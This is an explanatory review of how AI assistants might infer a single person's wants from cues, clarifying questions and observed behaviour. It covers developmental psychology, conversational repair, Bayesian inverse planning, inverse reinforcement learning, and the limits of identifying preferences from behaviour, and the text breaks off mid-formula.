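# Learning what one person wants from social cues, questions and observed behaviour

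## How people work out what someone else wants

People who help one another seldom receive full instructions. A good helper watches what the other person is doing, considers the time and place, and asks a short question when something is unclear. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) want assistants (AI systems or robots) to have the same skill, so that they can serve goals a person hasn't spelled out. The subject draws on developmental psychology and the study of conversation as well as computer science, because infants and people in everyday conversation already work out what others want, and psychologists and linguists have measured how they do it.

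Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, describe an AI assistant that fails to work out what its user wants. At 11 p.m., Tim is getting ready for a party and tells the assistant on his phone to "call Jon". He means his brother, who is listed in his contacts as "Jonathan", but the phone calls his boss and wakes him up. A human assistant would have known not to call a work contact at that hour, and would have realized that "Jon" could be short for "Jonathan".

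In their account, handing a task to an AI system involves three steps, any of which can fail. The person has to work out their own goal, then convey it to the assistant, and the assistant has to carry it out. Tim's call failed at the second step, since he knew whom he wanted to call and the phone was able to dial. Mark's case failed at the first, because he chose too narrow a goal. He built a recommendation system to keep people engaged on a social network and was dismayed when it made them more politically polarised. Ted's case failed at the third. He wanted a fair program for screening job applicants and left race out of its data, but the program inferred race from names, addresses and schools.

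Cues and questions mostly help people convey what they want, but they can also help with the first step, because an observer sometimes notices a want before the person has put it into words.

The standard here is what Korinek and Balwit call direct alignment, which means that an AI system pursues goals consistent with its operator's, whatever the effects on others. They contrast it with social alignment, which covers everyone the system affects. Their two cases about Mark, whose system causes polarisation, show how narrow direct alignment is. If the polarisation dismays him, direct alignment has failed. If he finds out and carries on, the system is serving his goals, and the failure is one of social alignment. An assistant that understands one person's wishes perfectly could therefore still help that person do harm.

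Their paper dates from May 2022, some months before ChatGPT, and they expected AI systems to be poor at using common sense to resolve ambiguities. A current model with access to the clock and the contact list would probably get Tim's call right, but the underlying problem remains because people leave out far more than surnames.

### Goals, instructions and cues

Korinek and Balwit define a goal as a summary description of what someone is attempting to achieve. It differs from an instruction, which is the words the person uses, and from intent, which is what the person means the assistant to do by a request or an action, including what goes unsaid. Tim's instruction was "call Jon". He intended the phone to ring his brother immediately, and his goal was presumably to have his brother along for the evening. The phone followed the instruction but didn't do what Tim intended. It could also have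 done what he intended without achieving his goal, for example by ringing his brother when his brother's phone was off and a text message would have reached him.

The assistant needs evidence to work back from an instruction to the intent behind it, and from that intent to the goal. A cue is anything observable that carries information about a goal, whether or not anyone meant it to. A signal is a cue that someone produces in order to inform. Tim's two words were a signal. The hour and his preparations for a night out were also cues, but he wasn't trying to tell his phone anything with them. *The Indexical Voice*, a work on what voices reveal in humans and other primates, describes cues as information given off and signals as information given.

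Biologists similarly distinguish signals from cues by how they evolved. Smit (2016) explains in *The Transition from Animal to Linguistic Communication* that a signal, in their sense, must have evolved because of its effect on others, and the others must have evolved to respond to it. A predator's height is only a cue because it warns other animals but did not evolve to do so. Cues can become signals, as when a dog bares its teeth before biting, rivals that notice in time can flee, and over many generations the bared teeth become a threat display. For human speech, Smit turns to the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that a speaker means something by trying to get the hearer to form a belief through recognizing that intention.

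The distinction matters to a helper because people choose a signal with an audience in mind, so the audience can reasonably ask why they chose that signal over another. That reasoning doesn't apply to the late hour, because nobody chose it to tell the phone anything.

### Helping before language

*Altruistic Helping in Human Infants and Young Chimpanzees* (Warneken and Tomasello, 2006) examined how much a helper can do with unintended cues alone. In the study, 24 infants aged 18 months watched a man perform ten tasks. Each task had a version in which he ran into a problem and a control version in which much the same thing happened but he had no problem. In the problem versions, for example, he dropped a marker and could not reach it, or bumped into the closed doors of a cabinet while trying to put magazines inside with his hands full. In another task, a book slipped off the stack he was building.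 In a fourth, a spoon fell through a hole in a box and he groped for it, apparently unaware of a flap in the side. In the control versions, he threw the marker down on purpose, bumped the cabinet doors while lifting the magazines on top of it, or deliberately tossed the spoon into the box. Each infant saw five tasks in the problem version and the other five in the control version, so each task compared 12 infants with 12 others.

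This experiment depends on its controls because toddlers like picking things up. If they had brought the marker back in both versions, we couldn't have concluded that they were reading the man's goal. In six of the ten tasks, with at least one from each kind of difficulty, the infants helped significantly more often when the man had a problem. Of the 24 infants, 22 helped at least once. In the other four tasks, they behaved much the same in both versions, so the skill is incomplete at this age.

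The timing also shows that the infants usually acted on cues, before the man had done anything that looked like a signal to them. For the first ten seconds he looked only at the object. For the next ten he looked back and forth between the object and the child, and only in the last ten did he say something like "My marker!" He never asked for help, thanked the child or gave a reward. The infants took 5.2 seconds on average to help, and 84% of their helping came within the first ten seconds.

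Warneken and Tomasello (2007), in *Helping and Cooperation at 14 Months of Age*, argue that an outstretched arm is not in itself a request, because requests usually come with eye contact or words, and most of the helping came before either. That study repeated the six successful tasks with 24 younger infants, aged 14 months. Eighteen of them helped at least once, but as a group they helped reliably only when the man was reaching for something. In the task with the spoon in the box, some groped through the hole just as he had. They seem to have been willing to help already, but either didn't understand the less obvious goals or didn't know what to do about them. A child can see only what happened, but has to detect a gap between that and what the person wanted to happen, a step Warneken (2013) describes in *The Development of Altruistic Behavior*.

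The 2006 experiments also included three human-raised chimpanzees aged between three and four and a half. A familiar caretaker played the man's role. Across the reaching tasks, each chimpanzee had 13 chances to fetch something in each version.

| Chimpanzee | Fetched when the caretaker was reaching | Fetched in the control version |
|---|---|---|
| Alex | 5 | 0 |
| Alexandra | 10 | 3 |
| Annet | 9 | 0 |

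The chimpanzees did not reliably help in the tasks with obstacles, wrong results or wrong methods, even in two added tasks that made the problem especially clear. Warneken and Tomasello concluded that children and chimpanzees are both willing to help but differ in how well they can interpret what another needs.

Three animals are a very small sample, and there is a simpler possible explanation for the fetching. *The proximate regulation of prosocial behaviour*, a review of helping and sharing across species, notes that keepers often reward captive primates for bringing them objects, so a reaching hand may simply have triggered a trained habit. Against this, Warneken cites chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda that fetched things for a human who had never dealt with them before, whether or not they got a reward, and others that passed a tool to a neighbour almost exclusively after seeing the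 neighbour reach for it. The chimpanzees' motive is still disputed, but on either account they helped only when it was conspicuous what the other wanted. Attention may partly explain this. Melis, Rossano and colleagues (2026), in *Chimpanzees follow human pointing when attention is engaged*, found that nine chimpanzees could use a pointing gesture to find hidden food when the human also called their names and imitated chimpanzee food calls, but failed when the human pointed without those sounds. Human infants understand helpful pointing by 12 to 14 months.

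*Helping Infants to Help* (Vreden, Köster and colleagues, 2026) studied 273 infants in rural Uganda, urban Uganda and the United Kingdom. Unprompted helping with dropped cups and bottles rose between 16 and 22 months of age. It was highest in rural Uganda, and at all three sites infants helped more if their mothers had been more insistent when asking for help in a separate task. These are correlations, and they may reflect willingness as much as understanding. Still, a toddler who hands back a marker has already had a year or more of people asking for things, which matters when comparing a machine with a toddler.

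### Asking back

When cues aren't enough, people ask. Linguists call it repair when a listener signals trouble with what someone has just said and the speaker fixes it. For *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems* (2015), Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues recorded informal conversation among families and friends in 12 languages from eight language families, including Argentine Sign Language. In 48.5 hours they found 2,053 cases of repair, or about one every 1.4 minutes. Even people who know each other well evidently misunderstand each other often in everyday conversation, and hardly notice.

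Three kinds of repair question accounted for 92% of cases on average:

- an open request, such as "Huh?", which leaves the speaker to work out what the trouble was;
- a restricted request, such as "Who?", which picks out the part that needs fixing;
- a restricted offer, such as "She had a boy?", which puts forward a guess for the speaker to confirm.

In all 12 languages, listeners preferred to ask the most specific question they could. They used "Huh?" or its equivalent in an estimated 39% of cases under ordinary conditions, 78% with background noise and 76% when they had been busy with something else. If one "Huh?" had failed to clear things up, the chance that the next question would be another open one dropped to about 17%.

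Being specific takes the listener more work but reduces the total for both people. "Huh?" is the easiest thing for a listener to say, averaging under four characters in the transcripts, against 13 for an offered guess. But it requires the speaker to say everything again, while a good guess needs only a "yeah". On average, the question and answer together were about as long as the original remark. Dingemanse and colleagues see an element of altruism in the listener's extra work.

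"You mean John?" is one of the study's examples, and "You mean Jonathan?" would have spared Tim his embarrassment. But the phone could have asked that only if it had already identified his brother as a likely match. The most considerate kind of question depends on a good guess, so inferring and asking are not strict alternatives. The study is also limited because it counts only the occasions when a listener noticed trouble. Tim's phone presumably found an entry that exactly matched "Jon", so nothing prompted it to ask. The recordings can't show how often people act confidently on a misreading.

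Asking someone to clarify may also be unique to humans. Kolff and Pika (2026), in *When grooming stalls*, analysed 311 grooming sessions among wild male chimpanzees in Uganda and counted 158 occasions on which an animal repaired its own message by repeating, replacing or altering a gesture that had not got the response it wanted. Other researchers have argued that only humans prompt the sender to clarify, although Kolff and Pika think that claim is hard to assess with existing methods.

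### Wants as numbers

To build any of this into a machine, computer scientists need a way to write down what a person wants. They usually use a reward function, a rule that gives each situation or action a number for how much the person wants it. Suppose Tim's reward function gives 10 for ringing the person he meant, minus 1 for ringing his brother by mistake, and minus 100 for ringing his boss by mistake at 11 p.m. The sizes of these numbers matter when the assistant is unsure which "Jon" Tim meant. Even if it thought there was a 60% chance he meant his boss, ringing the boss would score minus 34 on average and ringing the brother 3.4, so it should try the brother.

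Korinek and Balwit define a related concept, the utility function, which assigns a number to every possible outcome. They note that it assumes more than a plain ranking of outcomes does. Some orderly rankings can't be represented by any set of numbers, such as certain rankings in which one consideration always comes first and another only breaks ties.

A policy describes what someone does in every situation. Tim's would cover whom he rings on a Saturday night, whom he rings on a Monday morning, and what he does if the building is on fire. A reward function describes what he wants. An observer sees Tim's behaviour in only a few situations and has to infer what he wants from that. Korinek and Balwit write that one can in principle translate between goals and actions in either direction. But they caution that people pursue several things at once, with shifting priorities, and may behave in ways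 that fit no utility function.

Bayes' rule is the standard way to work back from evidence to explanation. It multiplies how likely each explanation was beforehand by how strongly that explanation predicted the evidence, then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. Suppose six in ten of Tim's past requests for "Jon" meant his boss and four in ten meant his brother, so the assistant's first guess is the boss. Suppose also that 2% of Tim's calls to his boss come this late at night, against 20% of his calls to his brother. Taking the hour into account gives 1.2 for the boss (0.6 × 2) and 8 for the brother (0.4 × 20), so the chance that Tim means his brother is 8 in 9.2, or about 87%.

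The calculation is easy once the 2% and the 20% are known, but Bayes' rule does not provide them. These figures describe how Tim acts given what he wants, which researchers call a behavioural model. The infants in Leipzig must have had a similar model, because they behaved as if people reach for what they want and do not throw down what they are about to use.

This leaves two questions to ask of the evidence. Can a machine use these cues (the reach, the late hour and the puzzled "Who?") as well as people do? If it can, would watching alone ever be enough to settle what a person wants? The helping experiments give some reason to doubt that watching is enough. The Max Planck Society's *Baby's helping hands* (2006) describes Warneken playing the clumsy adult himself. He was only pretending to need the marker, to see what the child would do, so the infants who handed it back had drawn a sensible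 but false conclusion from his behaviour.

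## Inferring a goal from watched actions

A toddler who sees a man groping for a spoon through a hole in a box infers what he wants from what he is doing. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, turned this reasoning into a calculation. Planning means choosing actions to reach a goal. Someone who wants tea, for example, realises that they need hot water and goes to the kettle. In inverse planning, an observer sees the walk to the kettle and works out which goals would have led a sensible person to make it.

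The observer lists the goals the person might have and predicts how likely someone with each goal would be to take each available action. The observer then compares these predictions with what the person did and uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each goal.

Most of the difficulty lies in the predictions. For Tim's phone, the behavioural model was just two percentages about late-night calls. Baker and colleagues replaced such figures with a general principle, that people tend to pursue what they want efficiently. An observer can apply this principle in a kitchen where they have never watched anyone. But people get distracted and open the wrong cupboard, so the model has to allow for mistakes.

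### The calculation

Researchers usually leave that room by assuming noisy rationality, which makes better actions exponentially more likely without making worse ones impossible:

P(a | s, goal) ∝ exp(β Q(s, a; goal))

- P(a | s, goal) is the probability that a person with this goal takes action a in situation s.
- Q(s, a; goal) is the value of the action, meaning how well the person can expect to do, by the standard of that goal, if they take it and then carry on sensibly. In a maze where each step costs effort, it is minus the total distance to the goal by way of that step.
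- β (beta) is how reliably the person picks better actions. At zero they choose at random, and as β grows they almost always choose the best action.
- exp raises the number e, about 2.718, to the power in the brackets.
- ∝ means "is proportional to". The observer works out the right-hand side for every available action, then divides by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Bayes' rule then turns the prediction around:

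P(goal | a, s) ∝ P(a | s, goal) × P(goal | s)

Here P(goal | s) is the probability of the goal before the person acted, and P(goal | a, s) is its probability afterwards.

Suppose a person comes into the kitchen to make a hot drink, and the assistant considers tea and coffee equally likely. A kettle and a coffee grinder are on the counter. If the person wants tea, they need the kettle but not the grinder, so the kettle has a value of 2 and the grinder 0. If they want coffee, they need both and can start with either, so each has a value of 1. The person picks up the kettle.

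With β = 1, a person who wants tea takes the kettle with probability e² / (e² + e⁰), or about 0.88, and a person who wants coffee takes it with probability 0.5. Multiplying each figure by the starting probability of 0.5 gives 0.44 for tea and 0.25 for coffee. Rescaling these to sum to 1 makes the probability of tea 0.64. If the person puts the kettle down when the phone rings, then comes back and picks it up again, still wanting the same drink, the probability of tea rises to 0.76.

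That is a modest rise for two choices that both fit the goal of making tea perfectly. Picking up the kettle is weak evidence because people who want coffee also do it half the time. How much an observer can learn from an action depends on what people with other goals would have done in the same situation.

| β | Probability of tea after one kettle choice | After two kettle choices | After one grinder choice |
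|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.03 |
| no limit | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0 |

A higher β makes little difference when the person takes the kettle, because one such choice can never raise the probability of tea above two in three. It matters a great deal when the person takes the grinder, since they may want tea and only be moving the grinder out of the way. With β = 1, three kettle choices in a row would then make tea the more likely drink again. With β = 2 it would take five, and an assistant that assumes people never make mistakes would rule tea out whatever it saw later. A slip will therefore badly mislead the assistant if β is too high, but the assistant will learn almost nothing from watching if β is too low.

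### Comparing the calculation with people's guesses

Baker and colleagues tested whether people reason in roughly this way. In their first experiment, 16 volunteers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) watched animations of a dot moving through a simple maze. Each dot represented an alien heading for one of three places, marked A, B and C. Each animation paused partway, and the volunteers rated how likely each destination was. The 99 animations varied the route, the position of C and the shape of a wall in the middle of the maze.

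The volunteers' ratings depended on which other routes the dot could have taken. When the wall was solid, a dot going round the top of it could have been heading for either A or B, and the volunteers rated the two about equally. When the wall had a gap that offered a short cut to B, they rated B lower after the same movement, because a dot heading for B would have gone through the gap.

The researchers compared the ratings with three versions of inverse planning. In the first, the dot had a single fixed goal; in the second, its goal could occasionally change; and in the third, it could have a subgoal to visit on the way. They also tested a simple rule that used only the dot's latest step and took the goal to be whatever the dot had just moved towards. In one further experiment, 16 volunteers saw the longest path and judged where the dot had been heading at an earlier point. In another, 23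 volunteers saw a dot make up to four trips to the same goal and predicted its route from a new starting place. The table shows how closely each version's predictions correlated with the average ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match.

| Version | Where is it heading now? | Where was it heading earlier? | Which route will it take next? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal that can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
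| Goal with a possible subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest step only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

No version of the model did best throughout. The model needed subgoals to predict a new route, because someone who makes the same detour from several starting places probably means to stop there. One small detour on the way home may be chance, but a person who passes the same corner from both the office and the doctor's is probably going to the shop on it. The volunteers became more confident when the dot's detour was longer or repeated more often, and the subgoal version closely matched their ratings.

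The latest-step rule did surprisingly well in the first two experiments because, on most paths, a dot's last move revealed its destination. The rule failed where the last few steps fitted both A and B but the earlier ones did not. Volunteers who had seen the dot go round the wall instead of through the gap rated A nearly twice as likely as B, while the rule gave them about equal ratings. An assistant that reacted only to a person's latest action would often be right, but it would ignore what the person's earlier actions had shown.

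The fixed-goal version fitted the first experiment's ratings best with a β of 0.5, while the version with changing goals fitted best at 2. The fixed-goal version allowed only one goal per path, so it could explain a change of direction only as carelessness. An assistant that models people's goals too simply will likewise mistake sensible behaviour for noise.

### Wanting something that isn't there

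Mazes of this kind don't allow for the person being mistaken about the world. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) added that possibility in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*. In their main example, a student leaves his office looking for lunch. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks sometimes come to campus, but there are only two parking spots. He can see the Korean truck in the near spot. He walks past it and round a building until he can see the far spot, finds the Lebanese truck there, and turns back to the Korean one.

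People who watched this judged that he wanted Mexican food most and Lebanese least, and that he had expected to find the Mexican truck round the corner. No Mexican truck appears in the scene, so a model limited to visible destinations cannot reach this conclusion. For each combination of what the student might want and believe, the 2017 model predicts what he would see from each place, how his beliefs would change, and where he would walk next. It then uses Bayes' rule to update its estimates of his wants and beliefs together.

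Sixteen participants rated the student's wants and initial beliefs in 73 such scenes. The model's predictions correlated with their ratings at 0.91 for wants and 0.78 for beliefs. When Baker and colleagues removed the possibility of false beliefs from the model, the correlation fell to 0.72 for wants and about zero for beliefs. Removing the penalty for walking lowered the correlations to 0.75 and 0.10, because a detour is evidence of a strong desire only if the student would rather avoid detours. A rule that used only the direction of movement did about as well as the full model on beliefs, at 0.77, but reached just 0.62 on wants, even though the researchers had fitted ten weights for it.

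In a second experiment, the participants knew which food the walker preferred but could not see the food carts, and had to work out the carts' positions from his route. The model matched their answers at 0.91, against 0.61 for the movement rule. A helper can use the same reasoning to learn about the world as well as the person. For example, if someone looks into a room and immediately leaves, what they were looking for probably isn't in it.

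These correlations are high, but they measure agreement between the model and people who watched the animations. The animated characters had no real goals against which to check either set of guesses. The researchers also left out five scenes in which no combination of wants and beliefs made the behaviour rational. The experiments are good evidence that people guess at goals in roughly this way, but weaker evidence that they guess correctly.

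### When the plan fails

Noisy rationality treats mistakes as slips by a person who knows the value of each action at every step but occasionally picks a worse one. Many real mistakes come from not thinking far enough ahead, and for these the formula can give the wrong goal. For example, in a maze where each key opens one door and is then used up, someone who wants a blue gem might use their only key on the nearest door and find another locked door behind it. They needed to collect two more keys first, and now they are stuck. Because opening the first door made the blue gem impossible to reach, that action has a very low value under the goal of getting the gem, and the formula counts it as evidence that the person wanted something else.

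Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) dealt with this in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* by modelling how people plan. Their simulated planner looks ahead through a limited number of possible situations, heads for the most promising one, and plans again when it gets there, or earlier if something unexpected happens. The limit varies at random, with medium-length searches more common than very short or very long ones.

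The search is also partly random. For each situation the planner might examine next, it adds the length of the path there to a rough estimate of the distance remaining, and its chance of picking that situation falls exponentially as the total rises. This resembles the noisy-rationality formula, but the noise affects which situations the planner examines, and once it has a plan, it follows it. Under this model, a short-sighted planner seeking the blue gem would walk up to the nearest door with the only key, so the failed attempt counts in favour of the right goal.

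The program infers a goal by keeping a collection of guesses, each consisting of a goal and part of a plan for reaching it. Whenever the person moves, the program extends any plan that has run out and gives more weight to the guesses that predicted the move. From time to time it drops the poor guesses and tries new ones. Unlike ordinary methods, it doesn't have to work out a perfect plan for every goal in advance, which is impractical in all but small worlds.

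In a pilot study, eight people watched ten paths through the gem mazes, six of which were inefficient or ended in failure, and judged the goal every six steps. The program's estimates correlated with their average judgments at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for a method based on noisy rationality. On one path, the walker set off without a key it would need and had to turn back for it. People quickly realised that it wanted the blue gem. The noisy-rationality method kept favouring the yellow one, because under that model undoing a step is a fairly likely mistake.

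The program was also good at guessing early, when a helper most needs to know the goal. A quarter of the way along the paths in the gem mazes, its top guess was correct 74% of the time. The noisy-rationality method was correct 44% of the time, even though Zhi-Xuan and colleagues had given it an unrealistic advantage by supplying the paths beforehand. Three-quarters of the way along, the method with this advantage was ahead, 80% to 74%. The ordinary version, without the advantage, did no better than chance among the three gems and took about 154 seconds per step, compared with the program's 0.86. But in a much smaller world with one taxi and three destinations, the ordinary version was more accurate three-quarters of the way along, at 92% to the program's 67%.

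Much of this comparison favours the program because the inefficient paths came from the same kind of planner that it assumes. A fairer test used paths from five people, who presumably planned in their own ways. Three-quarters of the way along these paths, the program's top guess was correct 79% of the time in the gem mazes and 73% in a task where people stacked lettered blocks to spell one of five words. That is good enough to be useful, though a helper who acted on every guess would get in the way about one time in four.

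Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that machines will have to learn not to treat a person's failure as a sign that they never wanted to succeed. The infants avoided this mistake when they found the flap in the side of the box for the man with the spoon. An assistant that made the mistake would infer that the man was reaching through the hole for its own sake.

### From a list of goals to a reward function

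All of these systems choose from a short list of goals that the researchers wrote. In the kitchen the list was tea and coffee. If the person is really filling a hot-water bottle, the calculated probability of tea still rises steadily, because the probabilities must add up to 1 and tea is the best explanation on the list. If the hot-water bottle is added as a third, equally likely goal with the same values as tea, one kettle choice puts tea at only 0.39, and further kettle choices can never lift it above a half.

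Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and point out that the goals people pursue are practically endless. A language model could use a description of the kitchen to suggest goals that a programmer would not have thought of, and the Bayesian calculation could then weigh these against the person's behaviour. The right goal could still be missing from the longer list.

A longer list also doesn't capture how people trade one want off against another. *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* (Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2023) studies a British game show in which two players secretly choose to split or steal a pot of money. If both split, each gets half. If only one steals, that player takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. A player who cared only about money would always steal, yet real players chose to split about half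 the time. The researchers therefore gave each imagined player a set of weights for how much they care about money, fairness and reputation, and used a single choice to update all of them. The resulting weights are a small reward function for that person.

Computing a reward function from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning, or IRL. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward function and the computer finds behaviour that scores well. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) sets out the reverse problem of finding the reward function behind optimal behaviour. It describes all the reward functions under which a given policy would be optimal, then gives three algorithms for choosing among them. Two of the three require the observer to know the entire policy, including what the person would do in situations that have never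 come up. They also assume that the behaviour is optimal, though people seldom behave optimally.

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied IRL to real driving. Earlier researchers had already combined IRL with noisy rationality, one action at a time, and Ziebart and colleagues built a version that covers whole routes. They collected location data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles, and divided it into about 13,000 trips. They described each route by 22 features, such as the miles it covered on motorways or local roads and the number of left turns. The reward for a route is the sum of these features, each multiplied by a weight, and the weights are what the algorithm has to find:

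P(route | θ) = exp(θ · f) / Z(θ)

Here f is the list of features for the route, θ (theta) is the list of weights, θ · f is the route's total reward, and Z(θ) is the sum of exp(θ · f) over all routes under consideration. Dividing by Z(θ) makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The algorithm starts with initial weights and predicts how drivers with those weights would travel. If the real drivers covered more motorway miles than predicted, it raises the weight on motorways, and if they made fewer left turns, it lowers the weight on left turns. It repeats this until the predicted averages match the real ones. Many patterns of driving would match them, so Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with maximum entropy, which adds no further preference between routes. This choice leads to the exponential formula.

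The formula scores whole routes, whereas the one in the kitchen example scores single actions. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them begin with the same turn. A model that chooses one action at a time splits the probability evenly at the first junction, so the route that starts with the other turn gets 50% and the two that share a turn get 25% each. When the model scores whole routes, each gets a third. The action-by-action method therefore makes drivers seem to prefer roads with fewer turn-offs, even if they don't care.

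Ziebart and colleagues tested the weights on 7,403 trips that the algorithm hadn't seen, giving it the start and end of each. On average, its most likely route shared 79% of its distance with the driver's real one, compared with 77% for the action-by-action method and 72% for a method that picked the fastest route. It matched at least 90% of the route on 53% of trips, against 43% for the fastest-route method. The drivers' wish to arrive quickly therefore accounted for most of what could be predicted about them, and the learned weights added a modest improvement.

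Once the algorithm has the weights, it can use them to infer goals. When a driver is partway through a trip to an unknown destination, the algorithm uses Bayes' rule to compare how easily they could reach each possible destination from where they are now with how easily they could have reached it from the start. If the driver has headed west, eastern destinations become unlikely because they are now harder to reach. Which of two western destinations is more likely depends mostly on how often drivers went to each before. Ziebart and colleagues suggest improving that starting estimate with the time of day, which Tim's phone did not use.

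Their weights describe the 25 drivers collectively, but an assistant serving one person needs that person's weights. One driver supplies far less data, and a taxi driver's route may reflect what the passenger asked for, so personalising the method by watching a single user may be harder than the researchers thought.

Economists who study travel have developed much the same mathematics in a different way. In *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of work up to August 2026, Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) show that under certain assumptions maximum-entropy IRL and two of the economists' standard models use the same equation to link future opportunities to present choices. They also warn that a model can match the routes people take without recovering their preferences, because IRL can usually find more than one reward function that fits. Weights that reproduce today's traffic may predict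 poorly after a road closes or a new toll is introduced. They found only limited evidence on how well learned models perform after real changes like these, or on a different road network. An assistant faces the same problem as soon as it starts to help, because helping changes the choices the person has.

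## Why the same behaviour fits many different wants

IRL can fit many reward functions to the same behaviour. Some differ in ways that don't matter to an assistant, and others can be told apart once the assistant sees the person in a new situation. But no amount of observation can distinguish a reward function in which the person likes what they keep choosing from one in which they hate it.

### Changes of scale

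Doubling all three numbers in Tim's reward function (10, −1 and −100) wouldn't change what the phone should do, and neither would adding 5 to each. The scale would matter if the phone had to weigh Tim's wants against someone else's, but it serves only Tim.

Adding a constant is harmless only when the person can't change how many times they collect it. If Tim got 5 extra for every minute of a call, he would have a reason to keep talking.

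If an assistant assumes people always act optimally, a reward function of zero everywhere fits whatever they do, since every action is then as good as any other. Assuming noisy rationality instead solves this problem, because someone with no preference between tea and coffee would then choose each half the time. A person who makes tea nine times in ten must therefore prefer tea.

### Wants that only a new situation can tell apart

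Suppose a woman walks home from work by way of a bakery, although there is a shorter route. Two reward functions that explain this are:

| | Work to bakery | Bakery to home | Total by way of the bakery | Straight home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glad to get home | 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Sorry to leave the bakery | 6 | −2 | 4 | 3 |

Both make the detour worth 4 and the direct route 3, so both fit her walk. Computer scientists call the difference between them potential shaping, which moves reward from one step to another without changing which route is best. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write it as:

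R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

- R₁ and R₂ are the two reward functions, and each gives a number for taking action a in situation s and ending up in situation s′.
- Φ (phi) is any number we like for each situation. In the table it is 5 for being at the bakery and 0 elsewhere.
- γ (gamma) is the discount rate, meaning how much a reward one step later counts compared with the same reward now. In the table it is 1, so later rewards count in full.

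Watching the same walk for another year wouldn't resolve this ambiguity. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that it remains however rich the data, if the environment and behavioural model are fixed. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a formula for the whole set of reward functions that fit. For any choice of numbers rating how good it is to be in each situation, exactly one reward function is consistent with both those numbers and the observed behaviour. More data gives a more precise estimate of the behaviour but doesn't narrow the choice of numbers.

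Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that under the usual behavioural models an assistant can safely use any of the fitting reward functions in the environment where it learned them, but has no such guarantee in a new one. Suppose the bakery puts out tables and starts opening in the evening, and both reward functions give 0 for staying itself. Under the first, the woman would get a total of 1 if she stayed and 4 if she went home, while under the second she would get 6 if she stayed and still 4 if she went home. An assistant that had learned the second would book her a table she doesn't want.

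Her behaviour on the first evening would resolve the ambiguity, which is why varied environments help, but they have to vary in the right way. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two small grid worlds that contain the same kinds of squares in different layouts. Teaching a learner only in the first left an ambiguity that could make it fail in the second, while teaching it in the second produced a reward function that worked in both. If the environments differ enough, the learner may not need to find the exact reward function. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a 2022 proof that what the learner learns will carry over as long as no environment's rules for what each action leads to are a weighted mixture of the others' rules.

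An assistant at home sees some of this variety without arranging it, on weekends and holidays or when the kettle breaks. But it still has to guess about situations that haven't come up yet. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows how far off such a guess can be, even when the observer knows the agent's goal and the agent always acts optimally. In the paper's example, a medical AI knows exactly how well each of two treatments works on ordinary patients. It then has to choose between them for patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Two beliefs about how blood pressure affects the disease fit everything the AI has done so far, but they lead to opposite choices. On a scale from −1 to 1, its preference for one treatment over the other could lie anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8. The example concerns AI systems,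 but people also have beliefs that an observer can't see.

### Three explanations for taking the cake

So far, we have assumed that the assistant knows how the person's wants lead to actions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption. It models a person as a reward function, which represents their wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all their good sense and biases. The observer has to infer both from behaviour alone.

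Consider someone who always takes cake when offered cake or salad. At least three pairs of reward function and planner produce this behaviour:

| Explanation | Reward for cake | Reward for salad | Planner | How to help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rational cake lover | 1 | 0 | Takes whatever has the highest reward | Bring cake |
| A perfectly irrational cake hater | −1 | 0 | Takes whatever has the lowest reward | Bring salad |
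| Someone with no preference | 0 | 0 | Takes cake whatever the rewards are | Bring either |

Watching the person in new situations doesn't help tell these explanations apart. We could put the cake across town or charge £20 for it. If the person still gets it, they may love cake that much, they may hate cake and have gone to great lengths to get it anyway, or they may have no preference and just act that way. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the person's entire policy, meaning what they would do in every situation, so it has nothing left to learn by watching.

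Asking people what they want has the same problem, because answering a question is also behaviour. A perfectly irrational cake hater would say "I love cake". We learn from answers only because we assume that people's words usually match their wants.

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that any reward function fits any policy under some planner. Their proof, which they call trivial, is that for any policy there is a planner that ignores the reward function and produces that policy. They compare the result to David Hume's argument that facts about what is cannot establish what ought to be without some further assumption.

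An assistant might hope to hedge. The half-maximal regret bound, which Armstrong and Mindermann take from earlier work on corrupted rewards, limits how well it can. Regret is the reward that a person misses because the assistant did something other than what was best for them. The bound is:

max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)

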